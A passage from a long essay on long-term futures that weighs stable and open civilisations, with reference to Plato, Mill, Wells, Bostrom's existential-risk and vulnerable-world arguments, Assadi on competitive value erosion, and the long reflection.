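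The mathematical model is more worrying for anyone who plans to wait. Its simulated groups became steadily more confident as they settled on the wrong answer, so to their members it would have felt like learning. If a civilisation waited until it felt 90% sure of its values but was still right only 60% of the time, waiting would be worth 64, no more than locking in at the start, and any risk it took while waiting would have brought no benefit.

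## A contented society that never changes

Suppose a society has no tyrant, has avoided serious moral error, and everyone in it is well off. Its people have heard about other ways of living and prefer their own. Its institutions, technology and customs will stay as they are for millions of years. If animals count morally, "everyone" has to include them. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. Many farm animals suffer so much that the world as a whole may contain more bad than good, however happy its people are. The society imagined here has no farms that cause such suffering.

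Harsher cases have already shown that stability isn't enough to make a future desirable. A contented society that never changes isn't another counterexample if it is good, and a defender of stability might say it is what they had in mind all along, but one good case doesn't make the general claim true. This case can still test the weaker claim that stability adds value to a good future. If sameness is itself a defect, making a good society permanent makes it worse in one respect, even when nothing about the society is unjust.

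### Plato's city and Popper's charge

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes an ideal city whose rulers must above all keep music and gymnastics in their original form. They may allow new songs but not new *kinds* of song, because Socrates accepts the view of Damon, a musical theorist, that when the modes of music change, the state changes with them.

Popper (1945), in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, treats the wish to stop change as the key to Plato's politics. Plato was born during the long war between Athens and Sparta, which brought epidemics, famine and the fall of Athens. Two of his uncles then led a reign of terror, and the democracy that replaced it executed his teacher, Socrates. On Popper's reading, Plato concluded that all social change is decay, and that people could escape it only by founding a state that never changed, which Popper calls "the arrested state".

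The argument for such a state is that any change to a perfect city will make it worse. *Popper Chapter 4*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Vermont, gives a more general form of the principle Popper attributes to Plato, in which change is bad when it moves away from the ideal and good when it moves towards it. On this principle, a perfect city should stay as it is, but only because stability preserves what is good about it, and every other city has a reason to change.

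Popper's book outraged classicists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, they accused him of using slanted translations and missing Plato's irony, and did find errors in his scholarship. But Klosko, in *Popper's Plato*, thinks Popper saw something true that needed saying.

The passage about music gives some support to both sides. Shortly before the ban on innovation, Socrates says that a state with a good start gathers force like a wheel, because good education produces better people, who then improve further. So Plato wanted to keep the method of education unchanged while its results kept getting better. His city is more static than most people would like, but it still allows some improvement.

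Many of Popper's complaints are about the methods Plato proposed, such as censorship, a rigid class system and "noble lies" told to the citizens. The contented society uses none of these, so those complaints don't apply to it. If something is still wrong with it, the problem must be that it never changes.

### What Mill and Wells wanted to keep moving

Economists of the early nineteenth century expected growth to end some day, and most dreaded it. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill reports that Adam Smith thought ordinary people would always be short of money in an economy that had stopped growing. But Mill thought a "stationary state", in which capital and population no longer grow, would on the whole be a considerable improvement on the England of his day.

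Mill's first reason was that growth had not done most people much good. He doubted that the machines invented so far had lightened anyone's daily work, because they had mainly allowed more people to live the same life of drudgery. He wanted rich countries to distribute wealth better, partly by limiting how much anyone could inherit, and to have fewer births so that wages stayed high. He also disliked the constant struggle to get ahead. In the best state, he wrote, nobody is poor and nobody wants to be richer. He also valued solitude and wild nature, which would disappear if people ploughed all the land to feed a larger but no happier population.

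However, Mill expected moral and social progress to continue, and to go faster once people stopped thinking so much about money. Inventors would keep inventing, but their machines would shorten the working day instead of increasing output. Until people had learned to want better things, he even preferred that they struggle for riches rather than "rust and stagnate". His argument therefore supports keeping the economy stable within narrow bounds, but not stopping cultural change.

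In *A Modern Utopia*, Wells (1905) made change part of the definition of a good society. He complained that utopias written before Darwin were "perfect and static", with each happy generation exactly like the last. He argued that a modern utopia must be "not static but kinetic", a hopeful stage leading to a long series of further stages.

Wells gives two reasons in the chapter against a static utopia. The first is that permanence is impossible, because nature brings bad seasons and new diseases, inventions help invaders, and even logic and language keep changing. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a permanent utopia would be bad if we could have one. The second reason is about people. Wells found the citizens of most utopias healthy, happy and well dressed but without personal distinction, and he thought the meaning of life lay in the meeting and clashing of individuals. This counts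 against a static utopia only if fixed institutions make people alike. His own utopia has some lasting features, including a single world state with a common language, and he describes the plan for it as a flexible compromise within which ever-new individuals can develop. A defender of the contented society could accept most of that description.

### Stagnation, plateaus and a rocket

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes two categories that the contented society might fall into. In *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, collapse and recover repeatedly, or *plateau*, with progress levelling off far below maturity. In a *flawed realisation*, humanity reaches maturity but achieves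 only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can put this right. Bostrom's examples include a rich civilisation of machines that aren't conscious, and one with vast numbers of very happy minds whose lives lack some other crucial ingredient.

If a contented society never advances beyond roughly our technology, Bostrom would classify its future as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone in it is doing well. He defines stagnation only by the level of technology, regardless of how good anyone's life is, and he says that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition. A contented society with mature technology is harder to classify, because we would first have to know how much better it could have been.

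Bostrom thinks a plateau would be an enormous loss, in large part because far fewer people would live. He estimates that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ more human lives. If people spread through the part of the universe they can reach, biological humans could live at least 10³⁴ years in total, which is 10³² lives of a century each. The contented society on Earth would have one life for every 10¹⁶ that were possible. But this is an objection to staying small, and a society could meet it by building identical towns on every habitable planet, without changing how people live. In the simple framework Bostrom uses, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one and it doesn't matter when a life takes place, so sameness in itself doesn't make a future less valuable.

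Bostrom also makes a practical argument by comparing humanity to a rocket. A rocket on the launch pad can stay there for a long time, though wind and weather will eventually destroy it, and a rocket in space can coast for a very long time. But a rocket in mid-air is burning fuel that will soon run out. If the pilot throttles back until it barely hovers, it stays up longer but then crashes. It would do better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. Bostrom thinks humanity is in mid-air, so it should aim for a sustainable *trajectory*, one with a high chance of avoiding catastrophe all the way to maturity, rather than a state it could keep up for a while.

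This is good advice for a society that depends on something it will use up. It may not apply to the contented society, which could still be on the launch pad rather than hovering if it has modest needs and few dangerous technologies. The comparison also doesn't show that sameness is bad in the end, since the rocket's destination is itself a sustainable state.

Baum and colleagues think a *status quo trajectory*, in which civilisation continues in something like its current form without radical changes, is unlikely over the very long term. The sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, and mass extinctions have been frequent enough that a civilisation like ours probably wouldn't last a billion years anyway. Farming and industry have already transformed society, so another transformation seems likely. Baum and colleagues admit that they might be underestimating our civilisation's durability,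 but think people living in it are at least as likely to overestimate it.

They also point out that "status quo" is ambiguous. It could mean that the state of civilisation stays the same, or that its trends do, or even that the rate at which those trends change does. A society that gets better by the same amount every century keeps the same trend, so it could satisfy both someone who wants stability and someone who wants progress.

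The physicist David Deutsch has a more basic objection to unchanging societies. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls a society static if it changes too slowly for its members to notice. He argues that because people constantly think of improvements, a society can stay static only if its customs disable their ability to criticise and create. He also thinks happiness consists in continually solving one's problems, which people in such a society can't do. If Deutsch is right, a contented static society is close to a contradiction. Even if one were possible, it would eventually face a danger that its fixed stock of knowledge couldn't deal with.

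Deutsch's account fits societies that punish new ideas. It fits less well with a society that listens to every proposal and keeps preferring what it has. Finnveden and colleagues imagined a society like this, thoughtful and open to arguments but unlikely to hear new ones. Perhaps no society could remain like that for long. But Deutsch's second point, about unforeseen dangers, applies to this society as much as to a repressive one, and it gives even people who love their way of life a reason to keep learning.

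### Goods nobody has discovered yet

The most familiar argument against a society that never changes is that it gives up whatever it would have discovered later. A contented villager in 1400 could not have felt the lack of the symphony or the novel, and would not have mentioned either if asked what else they wanted. Bostrom suggests that we may likewise be unable to imagine the best futures open to us. He writes that if a reliable genie offered humanity one wish for its future, we might all agree on a wish and still choose a badly flawed one.

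How much this costs depends on what the society has already and how long it will last. Suppose one society stays at 80 units of value per century forever. Another starts at 50 in its first century and rises by 1 each century, to 51, 52 and so on. After *n* centuries the fixed society has a total of 80*n*, and the rising one has

50*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2

| Centuries | Fixed at 80 | Rising from 50 | Ahead |
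|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2,400 | 1,935 | Fixed, by 465 |
| 60 | 4,800 | 4,770 | Fixed, by 30 |
| 100 | 8,000 | 9,950 | Rising, by 1,950 |

The rising society reaches 80 in its 31st century, but its total doesn't match the fixed society's until the end of the 61st. Everyone who lives in the first 30 centuries would be better off in the fixed society, while a person born in the hundredth, when the rising society has reached 149, would be far better off in the rising one. On these figures, the contented society is the better choice if we expect civilisation to end within 6,000 years.

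Most of the rising society's advantage comes from assuming it can rise forever. If no society can do better than 100, it reaches that level in its 51st century, takes the lead in the 64th, and is ahead by only 725 after 100 centuries. If the limit is 80, it never catches up and stays 465 behind. So the argument from undiscovered goods works only if there are important goods left to discover, and the people in the contented society may honestly disagree about that.

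Discovery also has risks. Suppose the contented society is perfectly safe, while each century the rising society has some chance of inventing something that destroys it before the next century begins. If there is no limit on how good the rising society can become, a risk of just under 0.4% per century is enough to eliminate its expected lead after 100 centuries. At 1% per century, its expected total is about 5,800, far below the contented society's 8,000. But as Deutsch would point out, a society that stops learning isn't perfectly safe either, and giving both societies some risk would narrow the gap.

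The contented society can still be good despite all this, just as someone who turns down a better job can still have a good one. But it gives up the difference between what it has and what it could have had. Someone choosing for all future generations would want to know how large that difference was before making the choice permanent.

### Does repetition wear out?

The contented society might lose value even if we don't compare it with anything else. Just as a joke is less funny the tenth time, the ten-thousandth century of the same life might be worth less than the first.

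Whether this limits the total depends on how fast the value falls. Suppose the first century is worth 80 and each later one is worth 99% of the one before. The total then approaches 8,000 but never exceeds it, and after about 500 centuries, nearly all of the value the society will ever have lies in the past. But suppose instead that the second century is worth 80/2, the third 80/3, and so on. These values fall much faster at first, but their total has no upper limit. It grows extremely slowly, from about 415 after 100 centuries to about 1,150 after a million. So repetition can add less and less without making the future's total value finite, though the difference might not matter much in practice.

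The philosopher Bernard Williams makes the best-known argument that endless life becomes tedious in his essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973). His example comes from a play by Karel Čapek, in which Elina Makropulos takes an elixir that keeps her at age 42 for 300 years. By the end she is bored, cold and indifferent to everything, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams thought this did not depend on her particular personality. He argued that *categorical desires* give people a reason to go on living. These are desires that people don't have merely on the assumption that they will be alive, such as to finish a book or see a child grow up. Someone whose character never changes will eventually have done everything that makes sense to her, and those desires will run out. If her character does change, she may avoid boredom, but the person who enjoys the distant future will care about such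 different things that her present self has little reason to look forward to it.

One reply is that some pleasures don't wear out. The philosopher John Martin Fischer distinguishes pleasures that people want only once or a few times, such as climbing a mountain to prove that they can, from those they can enjoy repeatedly if they space them out, such as good food, music and sex. A life with enough repeatable pleasures might stay worth living. Good food does seem to stay enjoyable, but it is less clear that repeatable pleasures could give someone a *reason* to live for another thousand years, which is what Williams was asking about.

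His argument doesn't carry over easily to a society with new members, because repetition bores only people who remember the earlier occasions. In the contented society, a child born in the millionth generation still learns to swim and falls in love for the first time. The fact that earlier generations did the same doesn't make either experience boring for her.

The other half of Williams's dilemma is also weaker for a society. Elina has reason to worry about becoming someone whose life no longer matters to her. A society's founders may feel the same about distant descendants with strange values, but those descendants can live well whether or not the founders would have approved. So a society can escape the dilemma in a way Williams thought a single person could not, by replacing its members and letting each live a finite life.

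If the members are themselves immortal, the argument applies to each of them directly, and a defender of the contented society has to explain why they aren't bored. We could stipulate that they aren't. But a person might feel fascinated forever by counting the same blades of grass, and many would still think the life was a poor one because it was monotonous, even if it never felt that way.

Some people extend that thought to the world as a whole. They think variety is worth something even if no one experiences it, so they would say that two different civilisations are better than two copies of one when the inhabitants are all equally happy. The view has some plausibility, since many people would rather save the last members of a rare species than the same number of a common one. But it conflicts with Bostrom's assumption that a second similar life doubles the value. It also has the awkward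 consequence that a happy child matters less if someone similar has already lived.

### Striving after the problems are solved

A third argument is that people should be working towards something, and that a society with nothing left to achieve has lost part of its purpose. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, thinks of humanity's future as a vast project, or a network of overlapping projects, that includes the search for justice, knowledge and art. We care about the shape of our whole lives as well as how pleasant each day is, and Adams says the same of history. On this view, one future could be better than another because it continued the project, even if welfare was the same in both in every century.

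This argument conflates the striving of individuals with the progress of civilisation. A society can stay at the same level for a million years while everyone in it strives. Each new violinist starts from nothing and may practise for decades, although violinists as a group play no better than their predecessors. The contented society lacks only the progress of civilisation, and most people throughout history had little part in that. Few medieval farmers contributed to any great advance, but it would be strange to say that they had nothing to strive for.

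The problem is more serious if technology makes even individual effort unnecessary. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom describes a "solved world" in which people have overcome disease, scarcity and political conflict, and machines do everything better than people can. People without jobs could fill the time with hobbies and family life, but mature technology could make many of those activities pointless too. You wouldn't need to exercise if a drug kept you fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into your brain. A robot might raise your children better than you could. Bostrom calls this condition *deep redundancy*.

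He answers that people in such a world could feel intense pleasure, and that technology could remove boredom. Their experiences could also have richer content, such as the appreciation of beauty or truth. They could do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals. A golfer could put the ball in the hole by hand but chooses to use a club, and that choice creates a real need for skill. Some purposes also depend on other people. If your friend wants *you* to sing at her wedding, a better singer is no substitute, and a community may want its living members to keep a tradition going.

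Someone can consistently see the end of a great struggle as a loss in one respect and still hope for it. Many readers will feel that golf is a poor replacement for curing smallpox, and people who valued the struggle against smallpox for its own sake would have had a reason to regret the cure. Yet doctors did not keep epidemics going so that their students would have worthwhile careers. On this view, a solved world would lack something that our world has but would be much better on the whole.

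*Deep Utopia* also raises the possibility that the most interesting discoveries will run out. Only one person can be the first to work out the structure of DNA. If the number of discoveries of that importance is limited, a civilisation that lasts long enough will make all of them, however restless it is. Wells's long ascent of stages would end. The argument from striving would then count against every sufficiently long future, and a society could avoid running out of discoveries only by ending early or learning very slowly. Each new person would still experience the smaller interests of a single life for the first time.

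### The case for staying the same

Someone who holds a total view, on which the value of a future is the sum of the welfare in it, has a simple defence of the contented society. At 80 per century, its total eventually passes any fixed amount. A brilliant civilisation worth 1,000 per century that lasted only five centuries would total 5,000, and the contented society would pass that in its 63rd century. If it survived on Earth for a billion years, its total would be 800 million.

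This defence is weaker than it seems, because a dreary society worth only 1 per century would also pass any fixed amount if it lasted long enough. It would take 8,000 centuries to equal the first 100 of the contented society. People who think that dreary lives can't add up to something better than a shorter period of excellent ones will want a different defence. For those who care about average welfare per person, the length of either future doesn't count in its favour.

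The other defence is that a society can keep the same institutions forever without its members all living the same life. Similarly, English grammar could stay fixed for a million years and writers would still not run out of new sentences. Unlike people frozen in one happy moment, the members of such a society would grow up, quarrel, change their minds and die. If a life had just 100 turning points, each with two possible outcomes, it could go in about 10³⁰ different ways. That is over a hundred trillion times the 10¹⁶ lives that Bostrom thinks Earth could still support. Many of those possible lives would differ only in small ways, but no one would have to repeat another person's life exactly.

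The strength of this defence depends on what stays the same. If the constitution and the level of technology are fixed, but people can still write new kinds of music and argue about how to live, the society is close to the one Mill hoped for, and most of the objections to sameness don't apply to it. Wells's complaint about people without personal distinction starts to apply if the music is fixed as well.

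Even in Mill's version, where the present members may all endorse the arrangement, each new generation has to endorse it too. If there is even a 1% chance per century that many people will want something different, this will probably happen within 100 centuries. The society must then either change or stop them from changing it, and if it stops them, it no longer has everyone's support.

A contented society could prevent disagreement by educating children never to want anything else, as Plato proposed, or by altering their brains or genes. Their contentment would then be weak evidence that the society suited them. Alternatively, the society could let dissenters leave and live by their own rules elsewhere. It would then remain both unchanged and voluntary, but different societies would form around it, and some of them might interfere with it.

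## A world in which nothing is ever settled

If it is dangerous to make anything permanent, a civilisation might try to make nothing permanent. It would have no final values, unamendable laws or fixed way of life, and it would stay open to any change people wanted to try. That openness would also expose it to changes that can't be undone, such as extinction or a tyranny that never ends. If it keeps running those risks, it will eventually suffer one of them, and the outcome will be permanent even though nobody decided to make it so.

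### How long openness can last

Suppose a civilisation has a 10% chance of going extinct each century. Its chance of surviving *n* centuries is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35% for ten centuries and about 1 in 38,000 for a hundred. Now suppose the risk starts at 10% but halves every century, as in the earlier example of an institution that keeps making itself more secure. The civilisation then has about an 81% chance of surviving a hundred centuries, and about the same chance of surviving forever.

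| Risk of extinction per century | Survives 100 centuries | Survives 10,000 centuries | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 1 in 38,000 | effectively nil | 0 |
| Always 1% | 37% | effectively nil | 0 |
| 10%, then 10%/2, 10%/3, 10%/4 and so on | 59% | 37% | 0 |
| 10%, halving every century | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Any constant risk leads to extinction in the end, and even a falling risk may not fall fast enough. A civilisation can survive forever only if all its future risks add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 10% a century and halves every century, the total is 20%. If it instead falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its starting value, the total grows without limit, so extinction is certain in the end, although it may take a very long time. Even when the total is finite, a slower fall lowers the chance of survival. If the risk halved only once every ten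 centuries, the chance of surviving forever would be about 13%.

Toby Ord uses the term *existential security* for a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. Since he counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, a civilisation that is safe only from extinction doesn't have existential security. Suppose that each century a civilisation has a 10% chance of going extinct and a 2% chance of falling under a permanent tyranny. Its chance of eventually going extinct is about five in six, and its chance of ending in tyranny is about one in six. If it cuts the risk of extinction to 1% and does nothing about tyranny, it will probably stay free for longer, but its chance of ending in tyranny rises to about two in three. If it eliminates the risk of extinction, it is certain to end in tyranny eventually.

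A civilisation that reaches existential security has locked in its own safety. If the risk halves each century, for example, the total risk remaining after ten centuries is only about 0.02%. So a civilisation can stay open about everything else for a very long time only if its safety is settled. No particular institution has to last for this to happen. Flying has become much safer since the 1950s, even though airlines, aircraft and regulators have come and gone.

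### When nobody chooses

A civilisation could avoid both extinction and tyranny and still be driven by competition in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an *evolutionary future*. Competition between businesses for customers, or between politicians for votes, doesn't make a future evolutionary if people set it up on purpose. An evolutionary future isn't bad by definition, but it could turn out drastically worse than what was possible, a risk that the political scientist Allan Dafoe named *value erosion*.

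Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farmers got more food from an acre than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi points out that nobody was in a position to choose it, so it wasn't really a mistake.

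A small competitive advantage can have the same effect if it lasts. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, but only one spends a little on music, and the other grows 1% faster in each generation as a result. After ten generations, the unmusical group is only about 10% larger. After a thousand, it is about 21,000 times larger, and people who care about music own hardly any of the world's resources, even though no one banned music or argued against it.

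Assadi describes two ways such an outcome could become permanent. If technology eventually stops advancing, the practices that win at that level of technology may keep winning forever. Competition could also change what people want, so that even if their descendants later gained control over their future, they would choose it according to values that competition had already changed. For example, digital minds that can copy and modify themselves might evolve to focus entirely on their jobs, losing whatever doesn't help them work, much as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might lose consciousness because it brought no economic advantage. Similarly, settlers spreading through space might gradually lose out to rivals who used every resource to make more settlers.

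In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Robin Hanson argues that evolution selects creatures that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted as many descendants as possible compared with their rivals. He expected that, with enough further evolution, our descendants would know they wanted this. He partly changed his mind in *More On Evolved Values*, where he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression on others. A press secretary has little reason to admit to wanting only more descendants, so our descendants might act on this value while sincerely professing nobler ones.

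A desire only for more descendants could be very hard to dislodge. People who held it could change their technology, religion and government whenever that helped them, without changing their basic aim. Anyone who came to care about something else would tend to leave fewer descendants, and the new value would die out. That would be lock-in by Finnveden's definition, and it would happen *because* the civilisation had left its values open to every pressure.

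Much of what we see today doesn't fit this picture. Assadi mentions that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and cheap energy would make them more competitive. Constitutions and religions also last for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. But he gives two reasons why the present may be unusual. First, most people now live far above subsistence and can afford things that don't help them compete. This may not last, because income per person can't grow forever on limited resources, and a growing population could eventually use up the surplus. Second, technology has been changing so fast that no set of practices has had time to crowd out its rivals before conditions changed. If progress slowed, competition would have longer to work, as it does in the example of the two groups.

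Competition also produced many things that people value, including their ability to value anything, so what wins is not necessarily bad. Assadi argues that being good and being good at spreading are different properties. Nobody has shown that they are correlated closely enough for a civilisation to rely on competition to produce a good future.

### What could hold competition back

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban profitable but harmful practices. Independent groups could agree not to adopt them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore what its rivals were doing.

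Agreements of this kind sometimes work without a government to enforce them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots and moved along by one spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best places. They monitored this themselves. Countries also agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. New technology could make agreements easier to keep, for example by letting a country prove that it has disarmed without revealing military secrets. But technology can also help people cheat. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for checking that a country was dismantling its nuclear warheads. The software had to look sound to expert reviewers but secretly accept fakes. The winning program could accept an object with only a tiny amount of nuclear material as a genuine warhead.

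Strong defence has protected some ways of life. Before long-distance sailing, farmers couldn't reach the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, so the islanders didn't have to compete with them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another, but by then competition may already have decided who lives in them.

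Assadi assumes that an evolutionary future is unavoidable if none of these conditions holds. Its probability is then at least

*P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination) × *P*(no strong defence)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers. Someone who gives each condition an even chance of holding should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more, leaving aside the chance that humanity goes extinct first. To get it below 1%, they would have to be almost 80% confident in each condition. The true figure could be much higher, because a world government might be able to hold competition back and still fail to do so.

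Whichever condition holds must also last. Assadi notes that a world government that lasted a million years and then broke up into rival states would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable. Competition would then start again. A civilisation that wants to choose its values freely for longer than that needs some lasting protection against competitive pressure, so it can't leave everything unsettled.

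Assadi nevertheless doubts that we should try to provide this protection now. If competition has shaped history much more than anyone's decisions, our decisions may not do much to stop it. This argument isn't conclusive, since technology might give future decision-makers powers that Stone Age farmers lacked. His other doubt is harder to answer. The most obvious way to control competition is to build a world government, which could become the permanent tyranny that Caplan fears.

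### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom reaches a similar dilemma by considering a different danger. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back once we have drawn it, because nobody knows how to un-invent something.

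As an example of a black ball, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have tried to keep the method secret, but other physicists would soon have found it. Governments might then have banned glass and batteries, executed people for possessing them and searched private homes. In fact, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But nobody knew that before doing the physics, so Bostrom thinks we were lucky.

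Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably stop states from harming each other, and people have a wide variety of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

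A few people would use such a weapon even if they knew they would die or be caught. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, which today would be over 8,000 people. Persuading half of them to change their minds would reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose we don't know how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and think the number is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000. The chance that there are enough willing attackers is then about 78% if there are 8,000 of them and about 72% if there are 4,000.

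Bostrom argues that only two changes, made together, would protect civilisation against most black balls. One is *preventive policing* good enough to stop practically anyone from carrying out a catastrophic attack. The other is *global governance* strong enough to settle the most dangerous disputes between states, such as those where each side would gain a great advantage by striking first. To show how far policing might have to go, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and computers monitor the recordings and alert officials to anything suspicious. He estimates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output.

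Bostrom argues against waiting for a black ball before building anything like this, because the system could take years to build and the warning might be a matter of days. He also points out that the great powers still have nuclear weapons after decades of living with the danger of nuclear war. A state could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler would only have to switch it on. He suggests designing it to require permission from several independent groups before anyone can use it. He doesn't say whether the benefits would be worth the dangers.

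The trade-off between extinction and tyranny is the same as for the global surveillance system discussed earlier, except that both risks now recur every century. Suppose, for illustration, that Bostrom's system cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 1% per century but added a 2% risk per century of permanent tyranny. A civilisation would then stay free for about 33 centuries on average instead of ten, but it would be twice as likely to end in tyranny as in extinction.

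### The case for liberty

Defenders of political liberty think Bostrom's remedy could easily do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. States committed most of the largest mass killings in history, often against their own people. A government that had to watch everybody forever would face resistance, and would be tempted to crush it and to block any invention that threatened its power, even a harmless one. It would also have reasons to look for black balls itself. Bostrom mentions that a world authority might keep nuclear weapons in case a state rebelled. Harsh surveillance could also make more people angry enough to want to destroy everything.

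Governments also often fail to use the powers they have. Many subsidise fossil fuels when they could tax them, because the people who benefit from the subsidies lobby harder than everyone else. A world government might therefore have the power to prevent a catastrophe and fail to use it.

The defenders propose letting many people invent things quickly. Many dangerous technologies may have an antidote, such as vaccines and protective masks for engineered diseases, and a free society has more people looking for one. Suppose ten dangerous inventions are on the way, and each carries a 1% risk of catastrophe per year for the 20 years it takes to find its antidote. The chance of surviving all ten is about 13%. If research went twice as fast, finding each antidote would take only ten years, and the chance would rise to about 37%.

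This is a good reason not to assume that slower progress is safer. But the benefit disappears if most of the risk comes as soon as people learn to use a dangerous invention, because a faster search wouldn't prevent the first attacks. Putting an antidote to use also takes time, and vaccinating eight billion people would be slow even if research were faster. Some dangers may have no antidote. Bostrom allows for cases in which attack remains easier than defence even when technology is fully developed.

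Hanson objects to Bostrom on different grounds. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says anyone looking for new reasons to want more government should look just as hard for reasons to want less. He also worries that planning around extreme, unlikely cases leads to bad policy. He says he has never seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. Anders Sandberg looked for such a trend and didn't find a strong one.

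This is fair evidence against the idea that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but weaker evidence about inventions that don't exist yet. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, since carbon dioxide puts out ordinary flames. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so once they had learned enough chemistry, one of them could set the whole planet alight, even though their records had shown no trend until then.

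Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but doesn't want to give up liberal institutions. He would rather change the incentives within them, so that companies profit from making protective technologies and pay for the harm that dangerous ones cause. He suggests a tax on dangerous AI, similar to a carbon tax. This would do little to stop someone who wants to destroy the world and doesn't care about the expense, but it might reduce the number of black balls that people draw while trying to make money.

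### Does competition punish caution?

According to an informal argument from 2026, extinction is the default for any civilisation, whatever technologies it invents, because caution is a competitive disadvantage. This is more pessimistic than the views of either Bostrom or his critics. Suppose astronomers discover that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 200 years, and that people could deflect it at great expense. Any country that starts paying now will fall behind those that spend the money on growth or weapons. Politicians who support the project will lose to those who promise quicker benefits. More intelligence wouldn't necessarily help, because the people who neglect the danger would become more intelligent too.

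Animals evolved immune systems because infections were common and often survivable, so those with better defences left more offspring. A civilisation can't learn from its own extinction, because nobody survives it. On this argument, competition erodes concern for survival along with other values, and the people who would lower the risk of catastrophe keep losing power, so the risk won't keep falling.

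The argument has drawn several sensible replies. It assumes nearly perfect competition, but real countries both compete and cooperate, as they did in the agreement on CFCs. A tribe or nation whose members pursue only their own short-term advantage may lose to one whose members work together, so competition between groups can reward some kinds of foresight. Societies can also learn from neighbours that collapsed. And a civilisation that spends a constant share of its income on safety will spend more on it as it gets richer.

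The pessimist can answer that limiting CFCs was fairly cheap, that there are too few civilisations for much selection between them, and that a single danger that came without warning could be enough to cause extinction. These are reasons to worry, but they don't show that extinction is the default outcome. If all the major countries agree to share the cost of deflecting the asteroid, none of them falls behind the others by paying. So the disagreement is largely about whether such agreements can last, which was also the main question in Assadi's account of value erosion.

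### What has to stay stable

Stability is necessary for a future that people can *expect* to be both long and good, but a future can be good without being secure or very long. At a constant 10% risk per century, about one in 38,000 civilisations would last a hundred centuries by luck. If life in one of them was good throughout, it had a good future even though it was never safe. A civilisation facing that risk lasts ten centuries on average, roughly the time since the Norman Conquest, and someone could reasonably call ten happy centuries a good future.

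Only a few things need to be stable. The risks of extinction and permanent tyranny have to fall and stay low. Unless the values that spread most easily happen to be good, something also has to keep competition from determining which values people hold. Religion, art, technology, borders and most laws could keep changing forever.

The power that keeps people safe could be quite narrow. Bostrom's argument supports policing only for acts that nearly everyone condemns, and global governance only for disputes that could devastate civilisation. It doesn't require a world government to run schools or set taxes. But such a power would be hard to keep narrow, because a police force that can stop anyone from destroying a city can also prevent people from organising an opposition.

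## A stable stage for deciding what comes next: the long reflection and viatopia

Some writers propose that humanity first make itself safe, then use the period of stability to work out what kind of future to aim for. They don't claim that it would be good for this period to last forever, so showing that a permanent society would be bad doesn't count against their proposal. But they have to show that the period could lead to something better, and that whatever keeps it safe wouldn't itself become permanent.

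### Safety, then debate, then action

The best-known version of the idea is the *long reflection*. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord divides humanity's task into three phases. People first make themselves safe by reaching existential security. They then take their time to debate what a good future would be. They try to achieve that future only after this debate, for example by settling other star systems.

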